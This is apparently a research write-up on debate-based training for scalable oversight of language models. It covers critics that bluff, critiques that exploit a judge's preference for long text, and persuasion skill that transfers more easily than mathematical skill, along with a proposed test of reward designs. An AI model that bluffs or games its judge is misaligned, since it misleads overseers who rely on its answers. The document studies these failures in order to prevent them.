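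Self-play is a further concern because the critic shares its weights with the model that writes the solutions. A designer who discards the critic's text still keeps a model that was rewarded for bluffing. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent mistaken rewards from making a model misaligned more generally, but the rewards for the critic's successful bluffs are also mistaken. Measuring the accuracy of mathematical answers wouldn't show whether bluffing had spread to other tasks.

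### Why the critic dominated without a word limit

In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's visible text, Kenton and colleagues saw the critiques grow much longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They attribute the critic's success to the judge's bias towards long texts. They add in their post that the critic can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer must write one that withstands whatever attack follows.

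The collapse differs from what Wells and colleagues saw, where accuracy kept rising despite the critic's tricks. One possible reason is that the critic won so often that right and wrong solutions earned almost the same reward. Suppose each vote goes to a correct solution with probability 5% and to a wrong one with probability 2%. A correct solution would then receive none of the eight votes in 66% of debates, and a wrong one in 85%. Most solutions, right or wrong, would earn the same reward, so the proposer would have little to learn from.

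The two experiments also differed in ways that could have protected Wells and colleagues' proposer. Their model could already solve most of its problems before training, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Wells and colleagues also limited each piece of text to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, which kept the critic from writing longer and longer attacks.

Word limits balanced Kenton and colleagues' own game, although the critic's private reasoning was still unlimited. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold text and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

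A short critique can be enough when the error is simple to state. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the proposer minimized an expression by assuming that a sum could reach a boundary value. The critic pointed out that no three positive numbers produce that value, and the judge worked through the equation and agreed. In another debate, the critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself in a correct solution about a geometric sequence. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the criticism.

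Kenton and colleagues warn that the word limit may do more harm when an error is subtle and takes longer to explain. Their experiments can't measure this harm well. The similar results at 50 and 150 words suggest that it was small for these problems, but an error in a large program or a long research report might take several pages to explain. The runs without a limit aren't a useful comparison, because the critic used the extra space to exploit the judge.

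Word limits work by removing some of the critic's options, and the choice of reward played no part in that. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the designer restricts the players. They would prefer a judge or rules that allowed longer explanations without rewarding length itself.

### Whether the critic has to be rewarded

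If most of the benefit comes from the judge reading a critique, the critic may not need a reward. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without training any models. For each question, it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

The researchers used selection to imitate training. To simulate a trained critic, they favoured the critiques that lowered the judge's probability most, as if choosing the best of ten. They then favoured solutions that kept a high probability despite those critiques. This let them strengthen one player without changing the other. They used 28 questions from three sets: programming tasks, puzzles with coloured grids, and proofs in the formal language Lean.

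On the programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding an unselected critique reversed this. Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three sets of tasks. Rebuttals helped with programming and grid puzzles but hurt with Lean proofs. Selecting the strongest rebuttals again added almost nothing.

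The averages don't show some differences between questions. On five of the ten programming tasks, stronger critiques helped because they contained a numerical counterexample. One proposed program used a formula for the average length of a random walk that continues until it has visited every point. An ordinary critique tested the formula on a path of three points, starting in the middle, and wrongly concluded that the formula was right. The judge gave the solution a probability of 0.59. A stronger critique used the same case to argue that the formula was wrong, and the probability fell to 0.

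The stronger critique was right to reject the formula, which gives 6, but its own answer of 4 was also wrong. The correct value is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The critique had been selected for convincing the judge, and its faulty calculation did that as well as a correct one would have.

Arcadia Alignment describes the result on critics as inconclusive. Its estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so it could have missed a small benefit. According to a later comment on the work, averaging the judge's opinion over several ordinary critiques raised accuracy substantially, while using the same number of critiques to find the single most damaging one added little beyond that, except on programming tasks with rebuttals.

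In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic. Both findings could hold if a fixed critic works at first and the proposer later learns to get around it. Selecting among a few dozen solutions wouldn't reveal that learning. Selection also treats each question separately, while training can teach a trick that works across questions. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did, possibly because a judge's weaknesses vary less from problem to problem.

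### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments varied only whether the debaters' rewards had a constant sum. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with no debate, and Arcadia Alignment compared stronger critics with weaker ones. Either result could reflect the extra information in the critiques as much as the opposition between the players.

Arnesen and colleagues' test of different reward formulas is the nearest comparison, but they reported only win rates from that test. Kenton and colleagues' runs with draws could also have been informative if they had reported figures and payoffs.

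In Anthropic's early experiments, each debater at first received a bonus on top of its zero-sum reward. The bonus came from a preference model, a system that predicts how much people will like a text, and it made the sum of the rewards vary. Anthropic later found that training without the bonus gave qualitatively similar results. The theory predicts this, because each bonus depended only on the debater's own argument and neither debater saw what the other had written. The game therefore remained strategically zero-sum, and the bonus gave the debaters no new reason to spare each other. The comparison provides little evidence about bonuses that do reward sparing.

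A fair test would have to distinguish between rewarding the critic for approving solutions and also rewarding the proposer when the critic approves. Suppose a solution is flawed, and the proposer gets 0.3 of the votes if the critic objects and 0.7 if the critic approves. The designer then adds 0.5 to the critic's reward for approving. In one version the proposer also receives 0.5, and in the other the critic's bonus is deducted from the proposer's reward. Each cell gives the proposer's reward and then the critic's.

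| | No bonus | Both receive 0.5 | Proposer pays critic 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic objects | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Critic approves | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |

The critic's rewards are the same in both versions with a bonus, and only the proposer's change. When both receive the bonus, the proposer gains 0.9 if the critic approves the flawed solution, so it has a strong reason to make flaws harder to explain. When the bonus is taken from the proposer, approval lowers its reward by 0.1. If the judge accepted more wrong solutions in the version where both gain, the shared interest would be the likely cause. If it did equally badly in both versions, the problem would be rewarding the critic for approving.

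The versions would need the same models, judge, problems, word limits and learning rate. Researchers could use the correct answers to measure how often the critic fails to mention a real error and how often the judge accepts a wrong solution. Each version would need several training runs, because variation between runs could easily hide an effect as small as the 2-point difference between debate and single-player training.

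Arcadia Alignment's method would be a cheaper way to start. Generating all the texts cost about $500 per question, but researchers could score the same texts under each reward to see which solutions and critiques it favours. The prompts forbade critics to concede, so researchers would have to change them to include approvals in the collection. The scores would show which way each reward pushes debaters at first, but habits that build up over many questions would appear only in training.
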